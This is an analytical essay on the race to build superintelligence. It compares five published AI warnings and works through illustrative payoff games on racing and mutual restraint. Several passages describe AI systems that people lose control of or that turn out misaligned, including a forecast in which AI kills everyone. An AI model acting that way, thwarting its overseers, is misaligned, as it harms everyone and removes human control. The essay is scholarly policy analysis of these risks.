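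Three years later, Grace was still having trouble getting this across, because people were building AI as fast as they could and called it a race themselves. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) responds by separating what people do from what it is in their interest to do. She imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are certainly playing chess, but for anyone who wants to win, the event is not a chess tournament, and their strategy is badly mistaken.

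The distinction matters because people use the race as an excuse. Some say it justifies moving fast even if that seriously harms others. Others give up on agreements because they assume the other side has too much to gain from winning to ever stop. Both positions are justified only if the incentives favour racing, and the fact that someone else is racing doesn't show that they do.

Grace's new image comes from the legend of Troy, whose people hauled a wooden horse into their city without knowing that Greek soldiers were hidden inside. In her version, several cities are each dragging in a horse because they fear their enemies will get one first and outclass them with whatever it holds. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy agents. She asks whether knowing that other cities are pulling in horses is enough reason to do the same.

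It plainly is not, and the horse image explains why better than the 2023 article did. A city can't learn what is in its own horse from news about a neighbour's. The British in 1940 at least knew that their own bomb would stay where they put it. But the horse image makes restraint look safer than it is. A city that keeps its gates shut has little to fear at first from soldiers in the horse next door, while a country that builds no superintelligence could still be destroyed by somebody else's. The thin ice image is more accurate here, since everyone on the ice falls in together, but it leaves out the enemy who gets safely across and uses the riches against you.

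Grace claims only that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly", so she does not rule out that it sometimes is. Her distinction also helps critics of AI warnings, because people who race against their own interests may keep racing after a misalignment warning.

### Five warnings, sorted

What people publish is often less pure than the four claims suggest. Five well-known texts make a fair test:

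- The extinction statement of May 2023 is a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Hundreds of AI scientists signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.
- *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about what could go right with AI.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a security plan for governments by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.
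- *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, is a forecast in the form of a story.
- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

| Text | Great power? | Lost control? | A dangerous rival? | What do the authors ask for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | Implied | Left open | None named | That the world make the risk a priority |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Yes | Mostly set aside | Yes, autocracies | A lead for a coalition of democracies |
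| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Yes | Yes | Yes, states and terrorists | Deterrence, controls on the technology, national competitiveness |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Yes, China | Nothing directly, since it is a forecast |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yes | Yes | Any builder at all | A worldwide halt |

The extinction statement, the best-known AI warning, is not clearly a misalignment warning. Its one sentence, which Time prints, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but does not explain how AI would cause it. The cause could be a runaway superintelligence or a terrorist who used AI to design a virus. The two comparisons also suggest different kinds of danger, because a pandemic spreads regardless of sides, while nuclear war is something that rivals do to each other. Even a general who feared only Chinese AI could have signed the statement sincerely.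 This vagueness probably helped to attract signatures.

Amodei's essay is much closer to a rival warning. He mentions the risks of AI at the start, then mostly sets them aside to describe the benefits he expects from something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In discussing war and politics, he fears that autocracies will gain the advantage. He proposes that democracies secure their supply of chips, build quickly, keep key equipment from their adversaries, and use the resulting military superiority, along with a share of the benefits, to win over other countries. If the autocracies gave up, most of the danger he discusses there would disappear. Yet Amodei had signed the extinction statement the year before, and by September 2026 he publicly favoured slowing down, so it is safer to use this method to classify texts than to classify people.

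*Superintelligence Strategy* warns about both an enemy's weapon and the technology's own danger. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the fear that AI could help a state find and destroy its enemy's nuclear submarines, and for the point that people could not control a superintelligence bent on thwarting them. The paper connects the two warnings by arguing that a state that tries to build superintelligence threatens everyone else whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it could dominate them, and if it fails, it might lose control of what it has built. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the attempt whichever outcome they expect. The paper argues against an American Manhattan Project because rivals would try to stop it, but it also calls for the United States to stay competitive and make more of its own chips. Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors, directs the organisation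 that published the extinction statement.

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal an advanced model from a fictional American company. When the company later finds evidence that a more capable successor is misaligned, it has to decide whether to slow down with its Chinese competitor close behind. In one ending it continues, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other it stops to build a safer system, which is possible partly because the American government has given it the computing power of its domestic rivals. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that they are predicting, not recommending. Still, a reader who wants a policy can easily take one from the happier ending, in which America has a big lead and uses some of it to work on safety.

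So the book is the only pure case of the five. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to frontier AI development, and do not even recommend an international coalition to do the work more carefully. They also expect people to misread the danger. They suggest that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might conclude that the real problem had been AI in the wrong hands, and ask permission to rush ahead with defences.

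But Yudkowsky and Soares cannot leave rivals out altogether. If anyone's superintelligence would kill everyone, a foreign project is a mortal threat even to countries that have none. The two writers accept that governments might have to use force against a country that defied the halt. A misalignment warning can therefore make a rival look just as dangerous as a warning about an enemy's weapon does. The warnings differ on the fourth step of Frisch and Peierls's argument, which concerns whether having the technology yourself would help. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would not, so their warning gives readers a reason to stop a rival's project but not to compete with it.

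The five texts are famous ones picked by hand, so the proportions mean little, but they are enough to show that the third premise does not cover everything people mean by "AI warnings". An official who read *Superintelligence Strategy* and then paid for chip factories would have understood it correctly, and critics could not say the official had mistaken a misalignment warning for a rival warning. Defenders of AI warnings could fairly say that the official had acted on the part about rivals. Concern about misalignment can also strengthen the case for staying ahead of rivals. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, a lead is valuable because it gives the leader time to deal with misalignment, so a reader who fears losing control may want a bigger lead than one who fears only China.

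## When racing is still the best reply

The defence of AI warnings assumes that the right response to a warning about a rival is to build first, while the right response to a warning about misalignment is to hold back. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, draws the same contrast between the atomic bomb and superintelligence, but concludes only that a pause can be in a country's own interest. Whether it is depends on how likely the danger is and on what the rival does.

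### A game for two countries

A simple game shows how these things interact. Two countries each decide, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs are only an illustration, and other numbers would move the thresholds:

- A country that wins the race and keeps control of its system gets W = 100.
- If both countries hold back, each gets S = 70.
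- A country that loses to a rival that keeps control gets L = 20.
- A catastrophe leaves both countries with 0.

The chance of catastrophe is p if one country races and q if both do. Two racers are equally likely to win. One country's average payoff is then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | S | (1 − p)L |
| **Country races** | (1 − p)W | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 |

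If the rival holds back, racing is the better reply only when (1 − p)W is greater than S. With W = 100 and S = 70, p has to be below 0.3.

Now suppose the rival races. A country that stays out gets L as long as the rival keeps control. A country that joins in has an even chance of W or L, as long as nobody loses control. Joining in is better only if (1 − q)(W + L)/2 > (1 − p)L, which here means 60(1 − q) > 20(1 − p). Staying out is therefore better only if the second racer cuts the remaining chance of survival by more than two-thirds.

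Four pairs of risks give three different kinds of game:

| p | q | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back against a racer | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 20 | 60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 70 | 80 | 16 | 42 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 18 | Trust dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 6 | Holding back is always best |

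If the technology itself carries no risk of catastrophe, the game resembles the situation in 1939, when the danger was that a rival would have the bomb. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it supports the claim that a warning about a rival's weapon calls for building it first.

Frisch and Peierls's own argument was slightly different, because they wanted the bomb only as a counter-threat. Suppose having the only bomb is worth 60 to Britain, and nobody having one is worth 70. Britain would then rather hold back if Germany does and build if Germany builds, which makes the game a trust dilemma. It should build once it thinks the chance of a German programme is above one in three. So even a warning about an enemy's weapon justifies building first only if the enemy is fairly likely to be building,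 or if the country would want the bomb even if the enemy weren't.

In the second row, superintelligence is dangerous and both countries know it. Racing alone carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and racing together carries a 30 per cent chance. Each country still does better by racing, with a payoff of 80 rather than 70 if the other holds back, and 42 rather than 16 if the other races. The defence of AI warnings overlooks this case, in which a misalignment warning is true and everyone believes it, but restraint is still not the sensible choice for either side.

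Once p rises to 0.5, a country no longer gains by racing while the other holds back. If q is 0.7, the game is a trust dilemma with two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. If q is 0.9, holding back is best even if the other country races, so the best response to a misalignment warning is unconditional restraint. With p at 0.5, this requires q to be above about 0.83.

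### How bad a catastrophe has to be

The threshold of 0.3 is the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe. Winning is worth 30 more than mutual restraint and catastrophe is worth 70 less, so the threshold is 30/100. If a catastrophe were nine times as bad as victory is good, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 10 per cent. If it were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1 per cent. People who think extinction incomparably worse than missing a prize can therefore reject a lone race even when the risk of disaster is quite low.

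This calculation is not specific to AI. If the physicists of the 1940s had found a large enough chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, the bomb would have passed the same threshold. The value of L does not affect the calculation, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back does not need to fear defeat, however terrible losing would be.

L matters when a country has doubts about its rival. In the trust dilemma above, holding back is the better choice as long as the country sees more than about a 29 per cent chance that the rival will hold back too. That is a low bar, because mutual restraint is so much better than anything else on offer. Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms, arguing that a treaty could work with imperfect inspection because each state would have little reason to cheat. In their own illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint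 is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race only 1. A one-in-nine chance of restraint by the rival would be enough. (This takes the lone racer to get 2 and the lone cooperator 0, as their text requires, though their table seems to have the two the other way round.)

### Better dead than Red

The analysis so far assumed that defeat, worth 20, was clearly better than extinction, worth 0. Many people who want to race see little difference between them. If L is 0, a country that holds back against a racer gets 0 whether or not the rival keeps control. Racing too gives it 50(1 − q), which is more than 0 whenever q is below 1. It should therefore join even a race with a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, because it might win in the remaining 1 per cent of cases.

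In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials who reason this way might accept a serious risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Taken literally, the slogan goes further than L = 0, since it means defeat is worse than death.

Katzke and Futerman describe a similar decision. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop it, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will take the 10 per cent risk. Katzke and Futerman contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought extinction worse than defeat. He said of the atmosphere problem that it would be better to accept Nazi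 slavery than to risk ending the human race.

Even in this example, the government's choice depends on treating the 20 per cent as fixed. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent would reverse the answer. In the game, too, with L at 0 and p at 0.5, each country still prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, by 70 to 50. If a country believes defeat is as bad as death, it is irrational for it to stop while its rival continues, but not for both to stop together. That belief does make stopping together harder, because with q at 0.7 a country would now need a 43 per cent chance of restraint by its rival.

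The opposite error is also possible. *Against racing to AGI* includes an argument that the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others, in which case losing would be much less frightening. If losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 60, holding back becomes the best choice in the third row of the table, whatever the rival does. If the rival races, holding back is worth 30 and racing is worth 24. So the case for racing depends as much on claims about how much power superintelligence would give its owner as on claims about misalignment.

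### Why the published models disagree

Formal work on the problem goes back to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which relates how cautious competing teams are to their ability, their hostility and their knowledge of one another. More recent models reach conclusions that seem contradictory, partly because they make different assumptions about whether a second racer adds to the danger and what happens if everybody holds back.

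Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses between a normal pace and a hurried one. The first to succeed gets A, the other gets B, and if either country hurries, both pay a cost c for the added risk. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival hurries still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

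(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if c is larger. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the slower country has one chance in four of coming first. Hurrying against a slower rival is then worth an extra 20 points, a quarter of the 80 that separate first from second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is less than 20.

In this model, hurrying is always the best reply to a rival that hurries. Once one country hurries, both lose c, and the second does not increase that loss by joining in. The same is true of the illustrative game if q equals p. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if the risk grew with the number of racers.

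The game can also run over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Countries can sustain restraint even when the prize outweighs the danger, provided that careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. This works best while AGI is unlikely in any given round. As AGI seems more imminent, these benefits count for less and the prize for more, so the agreement may fail just when people need it.

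David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a much bleaker result. Tan's two players are already close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which it is with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

- for the leader, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − π)D

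The term containing D is the same whether a player leads or follows, so leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. Suppose the system has an even chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy, and a disaster would cause a loss of 200. A player would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between 20 and 220 a suicide region. Doubling the size of the disaster widens this region but doesn't change the decision to deploy.

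The algebra is sound, but it assumes that somebody will deploy, because it compares only going first with going second. If waiting might mean that nobody deploys, the follower's expected loss is smaller and D no longer cancels. Tan accepts much of this when he distinguishes his model from RAND's. He treats the opponent's acceleration as given because the race he models is already under way. His result therefore applies to countries that have given up on mutual restraint, and it can't show that they were right to do so.

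Much depends on the danger being shared. If a failed superintelligence destroyed only the country that built it and left the other with 70, holding back would be the better reply to a racer even in the third row of the table, with a payoff of 45 against 42.5 for racing. Tan therefore recommends a financial penalty for deploying an uncertified system. Only the deployer would bear it, so it would not cancel out when comparing racing with holding back. He also recommends sharing the prize, since neither side needs to rush for something both will get.

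Tan then drops the assumption that both players are equally careful. If one believes that its own system is safer, it has another reason to go first, which he calls the saviour premium. The premium equals D, the loss from a catastrophe, times the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If D is 200 and the chances are 60 and 50 per cent, the premium is 20. If D is 2,000, it is 200. So the worse a player thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to race, as long as it trusts itself more than its rival. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several heads of AI companies.

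In Roussel and colleagues' model a second racer adds to the danger, but not by much. A country that pauses takes no risk at all, while one that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. The authors chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers, which makes it a reasonable guess and no more. They measure the cost of catastrophe, C, against the benefit of a safe win. For two evenly matched countries, a loser that gets nothing and fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds:

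- Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if C is above about 1.6.
- Pausing is the best reply to a rival that races only if C is above about 8.9.

The gap is large because pausing achieves so little once the other side is racing. If only one country races, it wins about 82 per cent of the time, so the overall risk of catastrophe is about 12 per cent. If both race, the risk rises to 15 per cent. A country has to fear catastrophe a great deal to give up an even chance of winning just to lower the risk by 3 percentage points. Between the thresholds, the countries are in a trust dilemma.

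A country that is well ahead has different incentives from one that is behind. Suppose that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both did the same thing, and that C is 3. Under the formulas, the leader's best reply is then to pause and the laggard's is to race, whatever the other does. They agree about how bad a catastrophe would be, but the leader will probably win anyway, while the laggard can hope to win only by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. The result suggests that a misalignment warning might persuade the leader but not the laggard.

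In this model, someone also still wins after a moratorium, though safely. The illustrative game treats mutual restraint as a settled peace worth 70 to both sides. In Roussel and colleagues' harshest setting, mutual restraint carries an even chance of total defeat, so countries find it harder to accept.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replace the single choice with a continuous one. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, and it grows as the gap widens. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, both racing and restraint are stable, and if it is high, only restraint is stable. The same three outcomes appear in the illustrative game as p and q rise.

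Restraint works better here than in RAND's model because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. A leader that pauses stops adding to the danger at once, and a follower adds nothing until it draws level. The firms can also keep advancing as fast as safety does. Suppose that two level firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year at full speed and that safety advances half as fast. Keeping pace with safety lowers their annual profit growth by 10 percentage points, so they are jointly better off doing so if racing carries an effective risk of more than 10 per cent a year. That alone does not make restraint stable, since each firm might still be tempted to break away. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a cheat can then build up a longer lead before the other responds.

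Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma without estimating the risk of misalignment. People who favour racing believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these beliefs: a rival might attack the project before it is finished, people might lose control of the superintelligence, and the few who control it might overthrow their own country's democracy.

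Those dangers combine. In the illustrative game, a 15 per cent chance of losing control is not enough to make a lone race unattractive, but a separate 20 per cent chance of a ruinous war raises the total risk to 32 per cent, just over the threshold. The danger of war comes from having a rival, and it would exist even if engineers could align their systems perfectly. A country might therefore be right to hold back for reasons that a misalignment warning does not cover. This strengthens the case for restraint and makes the contrast between the two warnings less clear.

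| Model | What follows if everyone holds back | Does a second racer add to the danger? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | No superintelligence | Left open | Trust dilemma |
| Abraham and colleagues | AGI at a normal pace | No | Prisoner's dilemma if the risk is small, trust dilemma if it is large |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Not considered, since someone deploys | No | A race, however large the catastrophe |
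| Roussel and colleagues | A safe win for one side | A little | A race, a trust dilemma, a pause by the leader only, or a pause by both |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Progress at the speed of safety research | Only by pushing the frontier further | Racing, either outcome, or restraint, as the risk rises |

These results come from models that depend on numbers nobody knows, and a modeller who wants to predict a race or a treaty can usually find assumptions that produce it. But in all of the models, a technology's own danger does not stop a race if it is small compared with the advantage of winning.

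### Leaders and citizens

The models treat a country as one person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation and give the example of an American governing party that has to think about the next election. A leader who decides whether to race may stand to gain or lose very different things from the people who live with the result.

Suppose that citizens value mutual restraint at 70, as before, but their leader values it at only 40 because he would lose prestige and perhaps office if the country gave up the race. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.7, the citizens are in a trust dilemma and want an agreement. Their leader gets 50 from racing alone and 40 from mutual restraint, so he is in a prisoner's dilemma. Even a rational leader who believed the warning would keep racing until the risk passed 60 per cent, twice the citizens' threshold.

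Leaders may also find victory more appealing than the public does. Katzke and Futerman fear for democracy because whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over fellow citizens as well as foreigners. The person in control might welcome that advantage, even though the public would consider it a disaster. An ageing founder might also hope that superintelligence would cure old age, and so prefer a risky attempt now to a safe one in fifty years.

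This objection has limits, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill leaders and founders too, so they have a stronger personal interest in avoiding it than in avoiding most policy failures. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, yet they still hold back when the risk is high enough, because a disaster would end those profits. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms with any concern for the rest of society would find restraint easier. Selfish decision-makers therefore do not make a race certain, but they probably raise the level of danger at which it would stop.

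### Both sides have to believe it

The thresholds so far apply to the risk each country believes it faces, since nobody can act on a risk they don't know about. Suppose one country accepts a misalignment warning and puts p at 0.5 and q at 0.7, while its rival thinks the warning is exaggerated and puts them at 0.1 and 0.2. If the first country holds back, the rival expects 90 from racing and 70 from holding back. If the first country races, the rival expects 48 from racing and 18 from holding back. The rival will therefore race whatever the first country does.

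The country that believes the warning knows that its rival will race. It gets 18 by joining in and 10 by staying out, so it races too, even though it believes the race has a 70 per cent chance of destroying both countries. An observer who saw only its behaviour might conclude that its government had never taken the warning seriously.

A warning that persuades only one side can still help if the danger is extreme. When q is 0.9, the country that believes the warning would stop on its own, cutting the risk to its survival from 90 per cent to 50. But the rival would carry on, so the race would end only if both governments believed that the danger was above the threshold. In a trust dilemma, each would also need some confidence that the other believed this.

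In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. In 2025 they also doubted that a race to AGI had begun. If they were right, American officials who raced in the belief that China was certain to race were making the same mistake the Allies made about Germany, except that the officials' own decision could make their belief come true.

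Abraham and colleagues think cooperation would need a shared assessment of the risks and a way to check what the other side is doing. A public warning can contribute to the shared assessment in a way that a secret briefing cannot, because each government knows that the other has heard it. But a government that believes only the part about how powerful AI will be sees more to gain from winning the race without becoming more afraid of racing.

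## How a warning about the technology becomes a warning about rivals

A misalignment warning can lead people to worry about rivals in four ways. They can believe that AI is powerful but not that it is dangerous. They can believe the whole warning and conclude that careful developers should stay ahead. They can suspect that a competitor issued the warning to slow them down. Or they can treat a danger to humanity as a danger to their own nation. Some of these reactions involve a mistake, and some are reasonable.

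### Believing in the power but not the danger

In the illustrative game, a country gains by racing alone if (1 − p)W is greater than S, where W is the value of winning, p is the chance of catastrophe and S is the value of mutual restraint. S stays at 70. Suppose officials at first see AI as a useful industrial technology, worth 60 to the winner and with no risk of catastrophe. Then someone warns them that superintelligence would be worth 100 to anyone who kept control of it, and that there is only a 50% chance of keeping control.

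| What officials believe | W | p | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Do they race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have heard no warning | 60 | 0 | 60 | 70 | No |
| The whole warning | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 70 | No |
| All of the power, less than half of the danger | 100 | 0.2 | 80 | 70 | Yes |

Officials race only if they half-believe the warning; those who never heard it and those who believe all of it hold back. The damage goes beyond one country because the warning can change the game between the two sides from a trust dilemma to a prisoner's dilemma. This happens if both sides half-believe the warning and put the risk of a two-way race at 0.3.

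The problem arises when officials believe one claim more than the other. Officials who accepted half of each claim would put W at 80 and p at 0.25. Racing alone would then be worth 60, so they would hold back. With these numbers, so would anyone who discounted both claims by the same proportion. But officials who dismiss the danger entirely will race once they accept a little more than a quarter of the claimed rise in value.

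People are likely to believe in AI's power more readily than in its danger, because anyone can watch a model write software, while the worst dangers concern machines that do not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Those policymakers would doubt its power as well as its danger, and Rendall and colleagues think this may even make a preventive war less likely. But impressive new systems weaken that scepticism, and they do much more to persuade people of AI's power than of its danger.

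The half-believers have made a serious error if the true value of p is 0.5, but have corrected an exaggeration if it is 0.2. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Their estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 per cent to above 95, so an official who settles on 20 per cent is hardly unreasonable.

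Whatever the true value of p, half-believers make a more obvious mistake if they forget Katzke and Futerman's point that a system strong enough to beat every rival would also endanger its owner.

### Keeping the careful in front

Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted the danger but wanted the United States to stay ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). A developer with a two-year lead can stop for six months and still finish first, which is impossible with a lead of two weeks. Aschenbrenner also expected Washington to use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime. Karnofsky had already noted in 2021 that a person who feared misaligned AI might want to move fast now, so that one country could get far enough ahead to take its time later.

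An example shows why this appeals to people who care only about human survival. Suppose a reckless developer will build superintelligence regardless, with a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a careful one could build it with a 20 per cent chance. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 60 per cent. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 40 per cent. But suppose the extra competition makes both developers hurry, raising the careful one's risk to 45 per cent and the reckless one's to 80. The overall risk is then 62.5 per cent, slightly higher than if the careful developer had stayed out.

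So a lot depends on how much harm haste does. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares what a developer can build with what it can build safely. Safety research raises the safe limit, and tests show whether the developer is about to cross it. But the tests are useful only if the developer can stop, and competition makes stopping difficult. Much of safety research consists of such tests, so racing lowers the value of the work that the lead was supposed to make possible.

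They also argue that racing leaves less time to study each generation of systems. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long before something more capable replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs powerful systems, both to study and to use as research assistants, so a slower pace would slow safety work too. That is a fair point, and if AI systems do most of the research, the number of months may matter less than how much computing power developers give to safety. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect developers in a close race to use most of their computing power to make their systems more capable.

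A lead may also be hard to keep. In 2025 the two authors put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale. Only the top level would withstand a determined attack by a well-equipped state. A rival that steals the leading model is no longer two years behind. Rivals can also learn from a model's answers or sabotage the project.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner never made clear how the later stages of his plan would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. An American monopoly might also help a dictator at home. Their hardest objection to answer is that the government would have to want to use its lead for safety, whereas they think the Trump administration seeks dominance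 and has shown little concern for alignment.

 A lead that nobody spends buys no safety, and the Allies did not slow down after 1942 although they were far ahead of Germany.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their case in a series of payoff tables, in which they ask readers to take only the order of the numbers seriously. The first table reflects the view of people who favour racing. It gives 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the mutual race to 1 because of the added danger, and racing alone to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation, which makes the game a trust dilemma. This last change matters most, since it would produce a trust dilemma even if racing alone stayed at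 4. Readers who trust their own country with superintelligence can therefore accept the conclusion, but only if they think the benefits of cooperation are large enough to make mutual restraint better than racing alone.

One more careful developer may not help much either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that gain from arriving early but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. In the model, the race does not slow if only one lab holds back, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. Adding labs makes each of them race harder, as long as the danger from a given research share doesn't depend on how many labs there are. Three racing labs get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on the share of effort they put into research would stretch it to 69 months.

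Safety work can lead a country to race. Hatz describes a model in which investment in safety raises overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The same can happen in the illustrative game. At a risk of 35 per cent, racing alone is worth 65 and the country holds back. If its researchers cut the risk to 25 per cent, racing alone is worth 75, so the country races and accepts a danger it had been avoiding.

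The saviour premium in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment", could spur on anyone who thinks their own side is the safer one, unless it also led governments to change the payoffs. Many people hope such a disaster would instead frighten everyone into cooperating.

People who follow this line of thought understand the warning but add three beliefs to it: that a reckless rival will carry on regardless, that their own side is more careful, and that their side would use its lead to work on safety. All three could be true, and several founders of AI companies have reasoned this way. But if two competitors each act on the belief that they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong. Karnofsky expects people to be overconfident about which countries and companies are the good ones.

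A careful developer could instead give its safety methods away. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and that the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would make a reckless rival safer without anyone having to beat it, provided the methods work on the rival's systems and reveal little about how to build better ones.

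### Suspecting a trick

A competitor who announces that a technology is too dangerous to build may be sincere, or may want everyone else to stop. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, treats suspicion of such warnings as a neglected reason for delay. In the model, two competing labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

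The two labs can get stuck in what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is a lag in which something stays in its old state after conditions have changed. Each lab is afraid of losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for taking action. The labs then fail to act together even after a compelling warning.

A separate calculation shows how much suspicion can weaken a warning. Suppose a rival initially puts the chance of serious danger at 10 per cent, and an honest lab's detector goes off in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of safe ones. In 1,000 cases, the detector would be expected to give 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, so a rival that trusts the lab should raise its estimate to 50 per cent after an alarm. Now suppose the rival sees an even chance that the lab would have raised the alarm whatever its detector showed. It should then expect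 95 alarms in dangerous cases and 495 in safe ones, so an alarm should raise its estimate to only 16 per cent. In the illustrative game, with W at 100, a 50 per cent risk is enough to deter a lone race, but a 16 per cent risk is not.

Distrust can therefore produce the same half-belief without any carelessness, because the rival has reasoned correctly from what it knows, even if it is wrong about this particular lab. It may also conclude that if a competitor is willing to lie to make others stop, the technology must be worth having. The rival has then taken a warning about the technology as information about its competitor's ambitions.

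A lab that wants others to believe its warning may be tempted to share only its most alarming results. In the model, this can undermine trust in the shared evidence. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that inspections can expose secrets, which makes verification awkward in practice. A rival that can nearly check the evidence is also likely to be nearly level in the race. In the model that Hatz describes, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, so the rival most able to believe the warning may also have the most to gain from ignoring it.

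### From humanity to the nation

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Somebody with authority says what the threat is, what it endangers and what emergency steps would remove it. The attempt succeeds if the audience accepts this, even if the audience is wrong. In a review of the theory, Balzacq and colleagues give the example of George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use.

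A misalignment warning is usually an attempt at macrosecuritisation, in which the thing to protect is humanity. It can turn into something else as it passes through a government:

1. Scientists warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity and ask for extraordinary measures.
2. Only governments can take most of these measures, so the warning goes to the officials who deal with threats to survival.
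3. Those officials have the job of protecting one nation, so they ask what superintelligence would mean for it.
4. They know much more about hostile states than about misaligned machines, so they concentrate on the state most likely to build one.
5. They recommend staying ahead of that state.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) shows how easily the third step happens. It names rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems as three threats to national security. Loss of control would endanger everyone, but the paper lists it as one of the threats to a single country. The proposed measures include military drones and preparations for cyberattacks on data centres.

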